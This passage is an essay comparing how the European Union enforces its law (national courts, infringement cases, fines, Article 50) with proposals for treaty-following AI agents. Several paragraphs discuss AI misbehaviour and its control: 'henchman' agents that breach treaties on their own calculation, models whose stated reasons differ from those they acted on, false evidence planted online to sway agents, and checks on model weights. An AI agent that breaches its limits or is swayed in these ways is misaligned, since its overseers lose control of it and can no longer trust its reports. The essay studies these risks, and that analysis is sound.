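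Their worry about successors applies less to a machine, which might keep the same goals for centuries if *AGI and Lock-in* is right. Their point about outdated policies applies more strongly. A policy may suit people when governments agree on it but not later, and without competition for office nobody has much incentive to revise it. Human officials soften this problem by quietly ignoring clauses that have stopped making sense. An enforcer that followed its rules exactly would keep applying those clauses.

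### Whether democracy explains the European record

A more damaging objection is that the Union may have stayed open to challenge because its member states are democracies, not because it depends on them. Opposition parties can campaign against the Union, newspapers can attack it, and a government that ignores them may lose office. Moravcsik himself thought that the most fundamental source of the Union's legitimacy was the accountability of national governments to their voters. Some of the best-known refusals came directly from voters. The Irish rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001, though they accepted it in a second vote the following year, and the French and the Dutch rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005. None of these challenges required national officials to delay carrying out European decisions. If democracy is what matters, an AI-enforced agreement among democracies might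 be contestable even if premises 1 to 3 are all true.

The Union's history can't easily separate the two explanations, because the Union admits only democracies and its centre has always been weak. Other cases help a little. The American federal government taxes, spends, employs its own officials and commands an army, and Americans still contest what it does by electing different people, so this evidently doesn't require a weak centre. But when eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government defeated them in a war.

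Hungary, by contrast, shows that a government can resist Brussels without answering to a healthy democracy at home. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary could no longer count as a full democracy, but its government continued to obstruct the Union. In December 2023 it blocked a fifty-billion-euro aid package for Ukraine, which it could do because the decision needed unanimity. It accepted the package only in February 2024.

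These few cases suggest that democracy and a dependent centre protect different things. Elections help people amend or reverse what an authority does, while a centre that cannot compel its members lets any one of them resist or leave, whatever the others think. If so, the objection limits the argument from dependence but does not defeat it. Citizens under an AI-enforced agreement might be able to vote for different rules, as Americans can, while their governments lose the power to refuse, which European governments have.

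Even a government elected on a promise to leave the cod agreement would find its boats unable to land their catch unless the agreement had an exit clause and the enforcing system obeyed it. An AI might do better here than people, since it could be built to honour the clause when human officials would stall. But the parties would then depend entirely on having written the clause well at the start. They would also have to agree to include one, which is harder when some of them hold no free elections and see no reason to let voters reopen the bargain.

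There is also some reason to doubt that democracy is a separate safeguard. A forum post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, suggests that a state's ability to produce weapons may become "detached from their popularity", and that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. If governments have respected their voters partly because they needed them as soldiers and taxpayers, then democracy also rests partly on dependence, and automation would weaken it at home while removing the states' leverage over the enforcer.

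The post is speculative. Its examples, Ukraine and Iran, are wars between countries and show little about how governments treat their own citizens. A government that could put down any protest might still hold elections because its members believed in them or because the courts insisted. Europe provides no evidence either way, since none of its governments has ever been able to do without its citizens' work.

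## The case that both would bind states through their own institutions

National judges have mostly strengthened European law, although the argument from dependence describes national officials as a constraint on it. They apply European law against their own governments, which does much to explain why governments obey a Union that cannot force them. Treaty-following agents would also belong to the state they restrain. If both systems bind a state through its own institutions, Europe and AI enforcement differ less than they first appeared to, and the premise that an AI-enforced agreement might not need the states it binds would be false for at least one design.

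### How national judges came to enforce European law

The Treaty of Rome forbade its six members to raise customs duties on trade with each other. In 1960 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8 per cent, up from 3 per cent. The company went to a Dutch tariff court, which asked the Court of Justice whether a private firm could rely on the treaty. Traditionally only governments could complain when another government broke a treaty, and the Dutch, Belgian and West German governments all opposed the company. In 1963 the Court sided with the company. It held that the treaty had created a new legal order that gave rights to individuals, and that national courts had to protect those rights, a doctrine known as direct effect.

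Direct effect would have achieved little if a parliament could cancel a European right by passing a new law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, held shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire from ENEL, the new state company, and argued that the nationalisation breached the treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court of Justice established the primacy of European law. It ruled that national law could not override the treaty, even if it was passed later, because the states had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights".

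Both cases reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg by a preliminary reference. A national judge who is unsure what European law means pauses the case and sends the Court a question. Any national court may do this, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal normally must. The Court answers the question, and the national judge then applies the answer to decide the dispute. If a national law conflicts with the answer, the judge decides the case without applying that law, but the law is not repealed.

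A British fishing dispute shows how much this power can do. A 1988 law in effect reserved the British fishing register for boats with British owners. The mainly Spanish owners of some of the boats, including a company called Factortame, argued that this was discrimination under European law. English courts had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament while they heard such a case, so the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, referred the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In June 1990 the Court answered that a national court must set aside any rule that stops it from protecting European rights. A few weeks later the House of Lords ordered Margaret Thatcher's government to stop applying the law to those boats, and it complied.

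A government that wants to disobey European law usually has to disobey its own courts. In the British case, no European official had to visit a port or ministry. Ministers can quarrel with a foreign court and suffer little for it at home, but ignoring the House of Lords would have meant defying the judges who also enforced their tax laws and sent criminals to prison.

In a 2012 essay on the European Union's crisis, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that one of the Union's main innovations is that its members submit to law they make in common while keeping their monopoly of legitimate force. People usually expect law to come from whoever holds that monopoly. If he is right, an authority can have power over states without being armed. His description also fits a treaty-following agent quite well, since the state would own the agent and any weapon it controlled, while a treaty agreed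 by several states would set the agent's limits.

Enforcement through national courts has grown greatly. *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (2026), a chapter in a book edited by Naurin, Šadl and Zglinski, charts the judgments of the Court of Justice since 1960. Judgments on questions from national courts rose from almost none in the early years to roughly 400 in 2019 and 370 in 2024, while judgments in cases the Commission brings against governments have fallen back to numbers last seen in the 1980s. The founders had planned for the Commission's cases. According to the chapter, the Court created the other channel, which lets citizens and companies challenge public authorities in national courts, and governments had not really anticipated it.

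National courts cooperated only because of their own view of the law, and some took decades to do so. France's highest administrative court did not accept until 1989 that a treaty prevails over a later French statute. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted the primacy of EU law with conditions, and reserved the right to check whether the Union had exceeded the powers its members gave it.

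### How a treaty-following agent would work

*Treaty-Following AI* deals with agents that a state deploys for its own work, such as logistics, economic planning, intelligence and military operations. The state sets their tasks and pays for the computers they run on. The other parties' role is to agree on the text the agents must follow and to check that they follow it.

The article warns about AI agents that are loyal to their government and indifferent to its treaties, which it calls henchmen. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order, leak it to a newspaper, or worry about prosecution after the next election. A henchman would do none of this, and might breach a treaty without any order if it calculated that the breach would help its state. Other governments couldn't tell whether its government had intended the breach, so a government that meant to keep its word could not prove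 it. Treaty-following agents would give it a way to prove it.

In the earlier example, an intelligence service orders an agent to break into a rival's electricity grid. Under the procedure the article sketches, the agent would write out its reasoning before accepting the task. It would look for provisions the task might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it would consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the task was to be a breach. If that exceeded the level of legal risk the parties had agreed to accept, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. It would check its own plans in the same way, though for routine matters it could use rules of thumb or the stored reasoning of agents that had faced the same situation.

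Van Gend en Loos needed a lawyer and two courts to challenge the higher duty. An AI customs agent that followed the treaty would not have charged it, even if no importer had noticed the breach.

The builders put the treaty text into the agent as a limit, so the agent has no legal duty to obey it and need not become a legal person. States could write much longer treaties, with obligations for a single military base or undersea cable, or rules that apply only if a certain technology appears. As in Europe, a difficulty arises in countries where a treaty has no effect at home until parliament turns it into national law. The article suggests that it will often be appropriate for such a country's agents to follow the treaty itself rather than the national law. *Van Gend en Loos* settled the matter in much the same way for European law.

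Under today's rules it may be hard to hold a state responsible for what an autonomous agent does. The article considers making agents legal persons under international law, but rejects this because it would separate them from the state whose promise they are meant to secure. It prefers to treat an agent's acts as the state's own, because the agent cannot run without the state's resources and the state can direct and stop it. The parties could write this into the treaty, since an agent might otherwise reason that it isn't bound because only states signed. European law already treats a state as answerable for its courts, as it has with Poland.

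The agent could interpret the treaty by the usual rules of international law, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These base interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words in context, the treaty's purpose, and what the parties have since agreed or done in applying it. Language models can already do some of this. In a 2025 experiment, AI-written submissions to a leading student competition in international law earned average to superior marks, although the judges found their legal analysis weak. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones it acted on. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law, but then reached their answers by a general search of the literature. Someone could also plant false evidence online of how states had applied the treaty, to change how the agents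 interpret it.

To reduce these risks, the parties could write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance, so that the agents had answers ready. It would give the agents a single interpretation to follow, as the Court of Justice does for national judges. Some differences would probably survive, because governments will want agents that choose whichever defensible interpretation suits them. According to the article, the parties might tolerate small differences as an unavoidable part of the arrangement.

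### Consent, withdrawal and amendment

The article bases the legitimacy of these agents mainly on the consent of states. It argues that a treaty that public authorities have negotiated and accepted has a better claim to guide AI systems than a code that a private company or a single government has written. It concedes that outsiders may still find the treaty unjust.

It also says that treaty-following agents could produce "(potentially) nearly irrevocable commitments", chiefly promises by the leading AI states to share future benefits with others. A weaker state has reason to doubt such a promise, because the stronger one could break it once its lead had grown. Nearly irrevocable commitments are meant to solve this commitment problem, but they are hard to reconcile with consent. One government's consent would bind its successors, as it does under any treaty, but the successors would find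 it much harder to withdraw it.

The article says little about how states could reverse their commitment. It lists withdrawal clauses and amendment procedures among the ordinary parts of a treaty, but leaves open when and how states should be able to withdraw or opt out of particular rules. If only some parties adopted an amendment, their agents could still work as long as each could identify which version applied to its own state. Agents would need retraining, or access to an up-to-date database, to take account of later agreements. The article also warns that states might withdraw if a tribunal strayed too far from what they had intended, so it evidently assumes that they could.

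Whether the treaty binds states may depend less on its clauses than on who controls the next generation of agents. States will replace their models often, and each new model must follow the treaty too. The article considers requiring current models to ensure this when they help build their successors, but doubts that states would give them the necessary access and notes the danger if a model had gone wrong. It also suggests running the agents through a system that locks certified models against changes. If a legislature then repealed the treaty, its own technicians could not simply update the agents to match.

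### When national judges have refused

National judges are not a good precedent for obedient agents, because they have sometimes refused to follow the Court of Justice. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused on 5 May 2020, in a case about the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank and the national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation to just below 2 per cent. By November 2019 they had bought about 2.1 trillion euros' worth. German complainants argued that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers. In 2017 the German court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which found the programme lawful in December 2018.

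The German court refused to accept the answer. According to its press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the bank had never shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the programme's effects on savers, tenants and homeowners, or against the risk of keeping unviable companies alive. The Court of Justice had asked only whether the bank had made a manifest error. The German judges thought that this test would let the bank gradually expand its own powers. They found the Court of Justice's judgment "not comprehensible" and held that it did not bind them. They reasoned that if national courts gave up all such review, the Union's bodies would have sole authority over the treaties, even where a new reading amounted to an amendment, although the states were still the "Masters of the Treaties". They also admitted that European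 law could lose its uniformity if any state could readily overrule it.

The ruling required the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part in the programme within three months unless the European Central Bank adopted a new decision showing that the programme was proportionate. On the separate charge that the programme illegally financed governments, the German court followed the Luxembourg court's reasoning despite considerable doubts about it.

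On the same day the ECB (2020) took note of the ruling and said that it remained fully committed to its mandate. Three days later the Court of Justice restated that only it could find a Union institution in breach of European law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The institutions then settled the dispute in practice, though neither court gave up its claim to final authority. The bank's governing council discussed the proportionality of its purchases in June and allowed the Bundesbank to pass documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds. In 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to order anything further. The Commission opened a case against Germany that year and closed it after the government formally affirmed the primacy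 of European law.

The Polish refusal went much further. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that an interim order of the Court of Justice about Polish judges was inconsistent with the Polish constitution. On 7 October, at the prime minister's request, it ruled in case K 3/21 that parts of the Union's treaties were also incompatible with the constitution. The prime minister's party, Law and Justice, had been remaking the courts since 2015, and the Court of Justice had told Polish judges that they could examine whether new judges held office lawfully. A disciplinary chamber that the government had created suspended several judges who did so.

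The Court of Justice later fined Poland a million euros a day for not suspending the chamber's powers, but the tribunal's rulings stood. The Court of Justice announced its judgment on them in *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), more than four years after the first ruling. It held that a national court with doubts about the Union's powers may raise them only through a preliminary reference, and that Poland could not rely on its constitutional identity to escape its obligations. It also found that the tribunal was not an independent court, because in December 2015 parliament had elected three of its judges to seats the previous parliament had already filled, and the appointment of its president a year later had broken Polish rules. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, wondered whether it was a mistake to take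 such a body's rulings seriously.

By then Law and Justice had lost power. The government that replaced it in December 2023 promised to respect European rulings, but coalition disagreements and opposition from two successive presidents delayed reform, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Parliament elected six new judges in March 2026. President Karol Nawrocki accepted the oath of only two, and the tribunal's president kept the other four from hearing cases, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* By the beginning of November, a rival judge had taken over the tribunal after its president was temporarily suspended, and protesters had clashed with police outside the building, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія відреагувала на кризу навколо Конституційного суду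 Польщі* (2026).

The German refusal ended in an exchange of documents, and the Polish one in a struggle over who the judges were. In neither case could the EU's Court of Justice replace a national judge or force one to change a ruling.

### Whether agents could refuse too

An agent could conclude, as the German judges did, that the body interpreting its treaty had overstepped its powers. But *Treaty-Following AI* treats such independence as a danger, and favours a tribunal partly because it would make "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" by agents less likely. The design is therefore meant to prevent the kind of refusal that forced the European Central Bank to explain itself.

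The German judges could refuse because they also answer to the German constitution, which limits the powers that a German government may hand over. An agent built only to follow a treaty would have no such grounds for refusing. A state could provide them by building agents that put its constitution first and obey its constitutional court when the constitution and the treaty conflict. The other parties would then know that the court could release that state's agents from the treaty at any time. European governments have tolerated this risk for decades, partly because the disputes have been about bonds and judges and have left time to negotiate. Rivals who want to stop attacks on each other's power grids would find it harder to accept, since one court's ruling could expose a country to an attack before anyone had responded. The more the parties' survival depends on a treaty, the less they will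 want agents that a national court can release from it.

The state could still switch its agents off. The article relies on this power to stop an agent at a moment's notice as one of its grounds for holding the state responsible. But switching agents off is a cruder form of refusal than the German court's, which rejected one finding, accepted another, and left the rest of European law in force. A government that shut down its treaty-following agents would lose all the work they did, unless it kept officials or other agents in reserve. The other parties would have good reason to object to a reserve of unbound agents. The article points out that if the treaty covered only some departments, a state could pass the forbidden tasks to one it didn't cover.

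A state that keeps its monopoly of force might also lose some of the freedom that Habermas's description takes for granted. Poland's police took orders from Polish ministers throughout the country's dispute with the Court of Justice, so the government could have relied on them to protect anyone who refused an intolerable demand from the court. If the police or the army consisted largely of treaty-following AI agents, they would still belong to the state, but the government could not use them to back a breach of the treaty. National judges have never had that much control over their governments.

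Law and Justice replaced the people who applied the law, which would be much easier to do with AI agents. The party needed almost six years to get from its first irregular appointments to K 3/21, and it acted in public, against resistance from judges and voters. A government could load new agents overnight, and none would protest. The article proposes verification as a remedy. Inspectors could check that a model's weights matched an approved version, monitor data centres' energy use, or require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server that audits its legal judgments or directly supplies the limits on its behaviour. Governments might still cheat by using hidden data centres or agents nominally operated by private firms, though large data centres would be hard to hide, according to the article.

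If the checks are weak, the agents remain the state's own, as its judges are, and a determined government could subvert them faster than Poland's Law and Justice party subverted the Constitutional Tribunal. If the checks are strong enough to prevent that, the government cannot alter its agents without the other parties' consent. It would still power the agents and answer for their mistakes, but the parties would decide together how the agents behave, much as they would with a joint enforcer. The government that Poland's voters brought in in 2023 began changing the tribunal, slowly and against resistance, without needing permission from Berlin or Paris, whereas a state under strong verification would need the other parties' permission to change the agents that apply its treaty.

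## Do governments check European law when they carry it out?

Most European rules never come before a constitutional court, but a government that dislikes one can usually weaken it quietly through its own ministries and inspectorates. If the argument from dependence is right, this freedom is a safeguard that AI enforcement would remove. But a government that agrees to a rule and then neglects it also breaks a promise to the other members, which is what advocates of AI enforcement want to prevent. Whether AI enforcement would remove anything valuable depends on how European governments use this freedom.

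### One directive, from Brussels to a restaurant kitchen

The Single Permit Directive covers people from outside the Union who live and work in a member state on a combined permit. The Parliament and the Council revised it in 2024. The new version gives permit holders a right to change employer and requires states to provide inspections, complaint procedures and penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*.

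Suppose a Brazilian cook has such a permit, and her employer pays her less than the wage in her contract. The directive should let her move to another restaurant without losing her right to stay, but the government of the country where she works could obstruct this at several points.

A government can start checking a directive before it becomes law, when its minister negotiates in the Council. Ministers often trade their support for exceptions, and this directive lets a state require most newcomers to stay with their first employer for up to six months. This is ordinary lawmaking, and the treaties were designed to allow it.

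The states had two years after adoption to pass their own laws. Seventeen missed the deadline of 21 May 2026. In those countries the cook has to rely on the old rules or persuade a judge to apply the directive directly.

A government can also pass a law on time that doesn't do what the directive requires. It might grant the right to change jobs but demand a form that only the present employer can sign. Or it might copy the directive word for word but hire only twenty inspectors to cover all the country's restaurants. Even with a good law and enough inspectors, a cook who wants to change jobs still depends on an immigration official, who may never have heard of the new right.

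Obstacles that arise later in carrying out European law are harder for the Commission to detect. Its lawyers can count missing national laws and compare existing ones with the directive, but they can't watch every immigration office. They rely on complaints, and people often don't complain. Drake and Bosangit (2025), in *Putting the citizen at the centre of EU enforcement*, studied air passengers whose flights airlines had cancelled during the pandemic. European law entitled them to a cash refund within seven days, but many airlines gave out vouchers instead. None of the participants knew which national body dealt with complaints, and none went to court. Their right to a refund came from a regulation, so neglect isn't confined to directives.

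### The infringement procedure

When the Commission believes that a state has broken European law, it can begin an infringement procedure under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It first sends the government a letter of formal notice, which usually allows two months for a reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and sets a final deadline. After that it may take the state to the Court of Justice. Article 259 also allows another member state to bring the case, after raising the matter with the Commission. Governments seldom do so, perhaps because they worry that other states could bring cases against them.

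A judgment against a state doesn't repeal the offending law. Article 260 obliges the state to comply, and if it fails to, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. If a state has not reported any law to transpose a directive, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to court, so a government that passes no law risks a fine sooner than one that passes a faulty one.

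The procedure is slow. In the European Commission's single market scoreboard for December 2025, open cases were 44.5 months old on average, excluding those about late transposition. States that lost in Court took an average of 64 months to comply, against a target of 18. These averages add up to about nine years, not counting the time the judges need. The sum is rough because the averages cover different cases and a few very old ones raise them. Still, a minister who breaks a rule today can reasonably expect a successor to deal with the consequences.

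### How often governments are late, and how often wrong

Governments routinely miss the deadline for writing European directives into national law and then catch up. In December 2025 the average member state had yet to transpose 1.1 per cent of the 1,022 single market directives in force, up from 0.8 per cent a year earlier, according to the European Commission. But for the seven directives that had fallen due in the previous three months, 61.9 per cent of the national laws were missing. In July 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against every member state except Denmark over a single directive on renewable energy, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission criticises numerous EU countries for failing to transpose legislation* (2025). Only twelve directives were two or more years late in some country.

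Late transposition is also the only breach for which the Commission opens a case automatically. Automatic detection evidently does little to prevent delay when the first consequence is a letter and any fine comes years later.

Dilution is harder to measure. According to the scoreboard, the average state has transposed another 1.1 per cent of directives incorrectly, with Hungary the worst. That figure corresponds to the Commission's 291 open cases of incorrect transposition, divided by the roughly 27,600 national transpositions that should exist. If the Commission opened fewer cases, the figure would fall without any change in national law. The figure also does not measure whether anyone applies the laws.

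### Why the Commission opened fewer cases

The Commission opened far fewer infringement cases after 2004, and Kelemen and Pavone (2022) tried to find out why in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* They compiled statistics on infringements from 1978 to 2019 and interviewed twenty-four people, seventeen of them Commission insiders. The Commission opened 95 cases in 1978, 1,952 in 2004 and 643 in 2018, a fall of 67 per cent from 2004 even though the Union had grown. Referrals to the Court fell by 87 per cent, from 259 in 2004 to 34 in 2016.

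Complaints from the public reached record levels in the same period, and national courts sent the Court of Justice more questions, so it seems unlikely that governments had become more law-abiding. The Commission's own explanation was that it had dropped small cases to concentrate on important ones, but Kelemen and Pavone found no sign of this. The Court gives important cases to larger panels of judges, and the panels hearing the Commission's cases did not get larger. The Commission also kept winning about 90 per cent of its cases.

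The interviews pointed to a political decision. José Manuel Barroso, who became Commission president in November 2004, wanted governments to support his proposals, but at summits prime ministers kept berating him about cases he had never heard of. He and his secretary-general, Catherine Day, took central control of the cases and paused them in the month before each summit. From 2008 to 2016 most cases also had to pass through EU Pilot, a confidential dialogue with the government concerned that excluded whoever had made the complaint. A former official said governments supported the system because "they get off the hook".

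Kelemen and Pavone call this forbearance, the deliberate under-enforcement of a law by people who could enforce it. Some of their interviewees were lawyers who had lost influence under Barroso and had reason to describe his reforms harshly. But an official who welcomed the reforms also described them as a way of getting on better with governments.

Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, replied that the statistics miss most of what the Commission does. It constantly sends governments requests for information, carries out informal inspections and holds meetings, and they thought this worked. They also noted that new cases rose by 13 per cent in 2020, and that the Commission still pursued Italy over quite small breaches. Condinanzi coordinated the Italian office that deals with infringement cases, so he knew these exchanges first-hand, but his government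 had an interest in keeping them informal.

The three lawyers were more worried that the Commission has no duty to open, continue or close a case, and that cases can last indefinitely. The Court fined Italy over waste in Campania eight years after the case began. Seven years later Italy was still paying the same fine, although it had made significant progress.

The two accounts are compatible. Kelemen and Pavone also found that dialogue had replaced many formal cases, and they accepted that it sometimes cleared up misunderstandings. They differ from their critics over how often it ends in compliance, which outsiders can't check. The Commission says it resolved 74 per cent of the 332 dialogues it began between August 2025 and July 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*, 2026), but we can't tell from that figure whether the Commission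 or the governments gave way.

The Commission has become more active since the exchange. It opened 552 cases in 2025 (Eunews, 2026) and 874 in the year to July 2026, the most in ten years according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). It referred 61 to the Court and asked for fines in 25. Still, 874 is less than half the 2004 number. Much of the increase probably comes from late transposition, since many directives fell due at once. In the year to December 2025, the Commission opened 257 single market cases over late transposition, and 170 new single market cases of all other kinds were still open at the end of that year. The new total is therefore weak evidence that the Commission has become more willing to confront a government over a bad law or idle inspectors.

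### Fines, deductions and frozen money in Poland and Hungary

Poland and Hungary tested what the Commission can do when a government openly refuses to comply. Poland did so over the Turów coal mine, near the Czech border. The Czech government, fearing for its groundwater, sued under Article 259. In May 2021 the Court told Poland to stop mining until it had decided the case. Poland kept mining, and in September the Court ordered it to pay 500,000 euros a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, and the mine stayed open.

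Poland had not paid, so the Commission deducted about 68 million euros from European funds it was due to send to Warsaw. The Union funds roads, farms and much else in every member state, and when a government ignores repeated demands for payment, the Commission can subtract the debt from the next transfer. The deduction does not need a Polish official's signature. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt, but the General Court, the lower of the Union's two courts, upheld the deduction in May 2024.

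The Commission used the same method to collect the much larger fine over the disciplinary chamber that had suspended Polish judges. Poland replaced the chamber in July 2022, and in April 2023 the Court halved the fine to 500,000 euros a day because it judged that Poland had carried out some, but not all, of its order. By the final judgment in June 2023, the total exceeded half a billion euros.

The fines were probably not the main reason Poland gave up the chamber. The Commission was also withholding about 35 billion euros in pandemic recovery money until Poland did so, and it could bargain over this money but not over a court's fine. In February 2024 it cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros in recovery and regional funds, after a new government had presented a plan to repair the courts but before it had passed most of the laws. In December 2025 Poland still had 38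 single market cases open, more than all but three other members, though it was one of only three countries that met the target for obeying Court rulings on time.

Hungary held out for longer. In December 2020 the Court found that it had unlawfully prevented people from applying for asylum and had detained applicants at its border. Scheppele's *The Treaties Without a Guardian* faults the Commission for acting slowly. The Commission did not ask for fines until November 2021, and seven years after the 2015 migration crisis it had obtained neither compliance nor a penalty. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros at once and another million for each day it failed to comply. The government refused to pay and threatened to send asylum seekers to Brussels by bus. In September the Commission announced that it would deduct the money from its payments to Hungary. A year after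 the judgment the daily fines alone had reached 365 million euros, and the asylum rules were still in force.

In December 2022 the member states also suspended about 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's regional funds, under a regulation that protects the EU budget when a country's rule of law is failing, and the Commission held back more on other grounds. A year later, after Hungary had changed some of its laws on the courts, the Commission made 10.2 billion euros available. The decision came the day before a summit at which Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, was threatening to block the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, and the European Parliament sued it over the decision. Over a billion euros of the suspended money lapsed at the end of 2024 because Hungary had not met the conditions in time. The recovery fund's rules also set a deadline,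 barring the Commission from making any payments after 31 December 2026, whatever a state's reasons for being late.

Deduction is the closest the Union comes to enforcing its law without the government's cooperation. It can stop a government from keeping the money but can't make that government change its policy, and Hungary in effect treated the fine as the price of its asylum rules. Deduction also works only because the Union already holds money that the state is expecting. The wider freezes hurt governments more, and they also gave the Commission the most room to bargain.

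### Whether resistance protects anyone

If governments check European law when they carry it out, their resistance should sometimes change the common rules. It has, mainly when many governments resisted at once. Scheppele notes that nearly every member state broke the Union's limits on public borrowing after the financial crisis of 2008, and that by 2016 the Commission had not fined any of them. Early in the pandemic, governments closed borders in ways that European law did not allow, and the Commission loosened several rules so that most member states would not be in breach. She gives these as examples of weak enforcement, but they also show governments getting relief from rules that had become very hard to follow, faster than a treaty amendment could have provided it.

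A single government can also resist quietly. If the country where the cook works has too few inspectors, restaurants can underpay her even though no parliament has voted to allow it, and the other members may never learn of it. The restaurant gains, and so do ministers who would rather not spend money on inspectors. She can't vote in that country's national elections, so the electoral check that Moravcsik emphasised doesn't protect her. The secrecy of the dialogues makes this worse. Even the European Parliament has trouble following what happens. In its resolution *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*, it regretted that the Commission had published no monitoring report for 2024, after producing one every year since 1983.

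Quiet resistance can still be justified, for example when a small country neglects a rule that suits large ones and that it could never get the Council to change. But the procedure doesn't distinguish that country from one whose ministers are protecting a friend's business. The Commission was lenient with almost every government, whatever its reasons.

Governments do restrain the Union through how they implement its law, but this helps citizens only when their government is on their side. The best evidence that this check is worth keeping comes from the emergencies, when governments openly broke the rules and the Commission had to respond.

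### What software would change

The Commission has begun using AI to help staff find overlaps, inconsistencies and duplication between legal acts, according to the Armenian news site Mitk's account of the Commission's November 2026 annual report. The account mentions no tool for checking what governments do. Academics have proposed using AI for such checks. Sartor and Dal Pont's *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* makes recommendations to the European Parliament on using AI to monitor more accurately and efficiently. Drake and Bosangit suggest that AI could search complaints, court decisions and news reports for breaches. They want people to make the final judgement wherever fundamental rights are involved, partly because these systems can produce plausible claims without evidence.

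The Union comes closest to automated enforcement in farming. Since 2023 it has required national authorities to use satellite images, or something equivalent, to check whether farmers are doing what they claim subsidies for. National agencies run the software that does the checking and decide what to do with the results. A government that wanted to go easy on its farmers would find this harder than before, but it would still control the agency.

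Better monitoring alone would probably change less than its advocates hope, because who sees the results matters at least as much as how accurate they are. After 2004 cases fell while complaints rose, so the Commission did not lack information. An AI system that reported only to the Commission would leave it free to ignore violations, and would have given Barroso a longer list of embarrassing cases to take to summits. If the system published its findings, the cook's trade union could take them to a national court or a newspaper, and the Commission would have to defend its inaction in public.

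Software that applied the rules would go much further. Suppose every immigration office used one system that updated the cook's permit as soon as she found another job and compared her pay with her contract. Her government could no longer deny her the right by neglect, and she would be better off. But suppose similar software had run Europe's borders in March 2020, with instructions to keep them open as the law required. Governments could not have closed them first and argued about it afterwards. Someone would have needed the authority to suspend the rule and had to use it within hours.

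The builders of an AI-enforced agreement could plan for this, for example by having a rule suspended for six months if a third of the parties ask, with their names and reasons on record. That would preserve the part of the European check that has worked best and require governments to use it openly, but it would not help a government with no allies.

Governments would also have reason to demand more exceptions at the start, or to agree to fewer rules, if they knew that software would apply every clause exactly and that enforcement couldn't be relaxed later. Barroso relaxed enforcement because he believed that strictness was losing him support for new laws, and governments did become friendlier once he had. An AI-enforced agreement might therefore spread more slowly than European law did, since governments accepted European integration partly because they expected that they could fall short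 of it.

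## Leaving: Article 50, Brexit and exit from an AI-enforced agreement

A government that can neither ignore a European rule nor get it changed can still leave the Union. The United Kingdom left in 2020 under Article 50, a clause that had been in the treaties for only ten years. Its departure is the best evidence that a state can reverse European integration.

### Whether members could leave before 2009

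The Treaty of Rome had no end date and no withdrawal clause, so lawyers disagreed about whether a member could leave at all. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can't leave without the other parties' consent unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

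Lawyers who thought membership was permanent could cite *Costa v ENEL*, in which the Court of Justice had called the states' loss of sovereign rights permanent. Others replied that the members were still sovereign. The British government held a referendum in 1975 on whether to stay, which would have made little sense if the country couldn't leave. In 1993 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could ultimately revoke its membership. No state tested the question. Greenland left in 1985 after a referendum, but it is part of Denmark, and the member states amended the treaties to let it go.

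The withdrawal clause came from the Convention on the Future of Europe, an assembly of national and European politicians that drafted a constitution for the Union in 2002 and 2003. Some members opposed the clause because a government could threaten to leave to win concessions. John Kerr, the British diplomat who ran the Convention's secretariat, later said he had imagined the clause being used by an authoritarian leader who stormed out after the other members had suspended his country's rights. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but governments put the clause in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect on 1 December 2009.

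### Article 50, clause by clause

The clause is now Article 50 of the European Union's main treaty. Its first paragraph allows any member state to decide to withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". The state doesn't need a reason or the other members' permission, but it may need approval from its own institutions. In January 2017, for example, the British Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not give notice until Parliament had passed a law authorising them to do so.

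Under the second paragraph of Article 50, a state that decides to leave notifies the European Council. The Union must then negotiate an agreement with the state on the terms of its departure, taking account of their future relationship. The Council of ministers concludes the agreement by qualified majority, once the European Parliament has consented.

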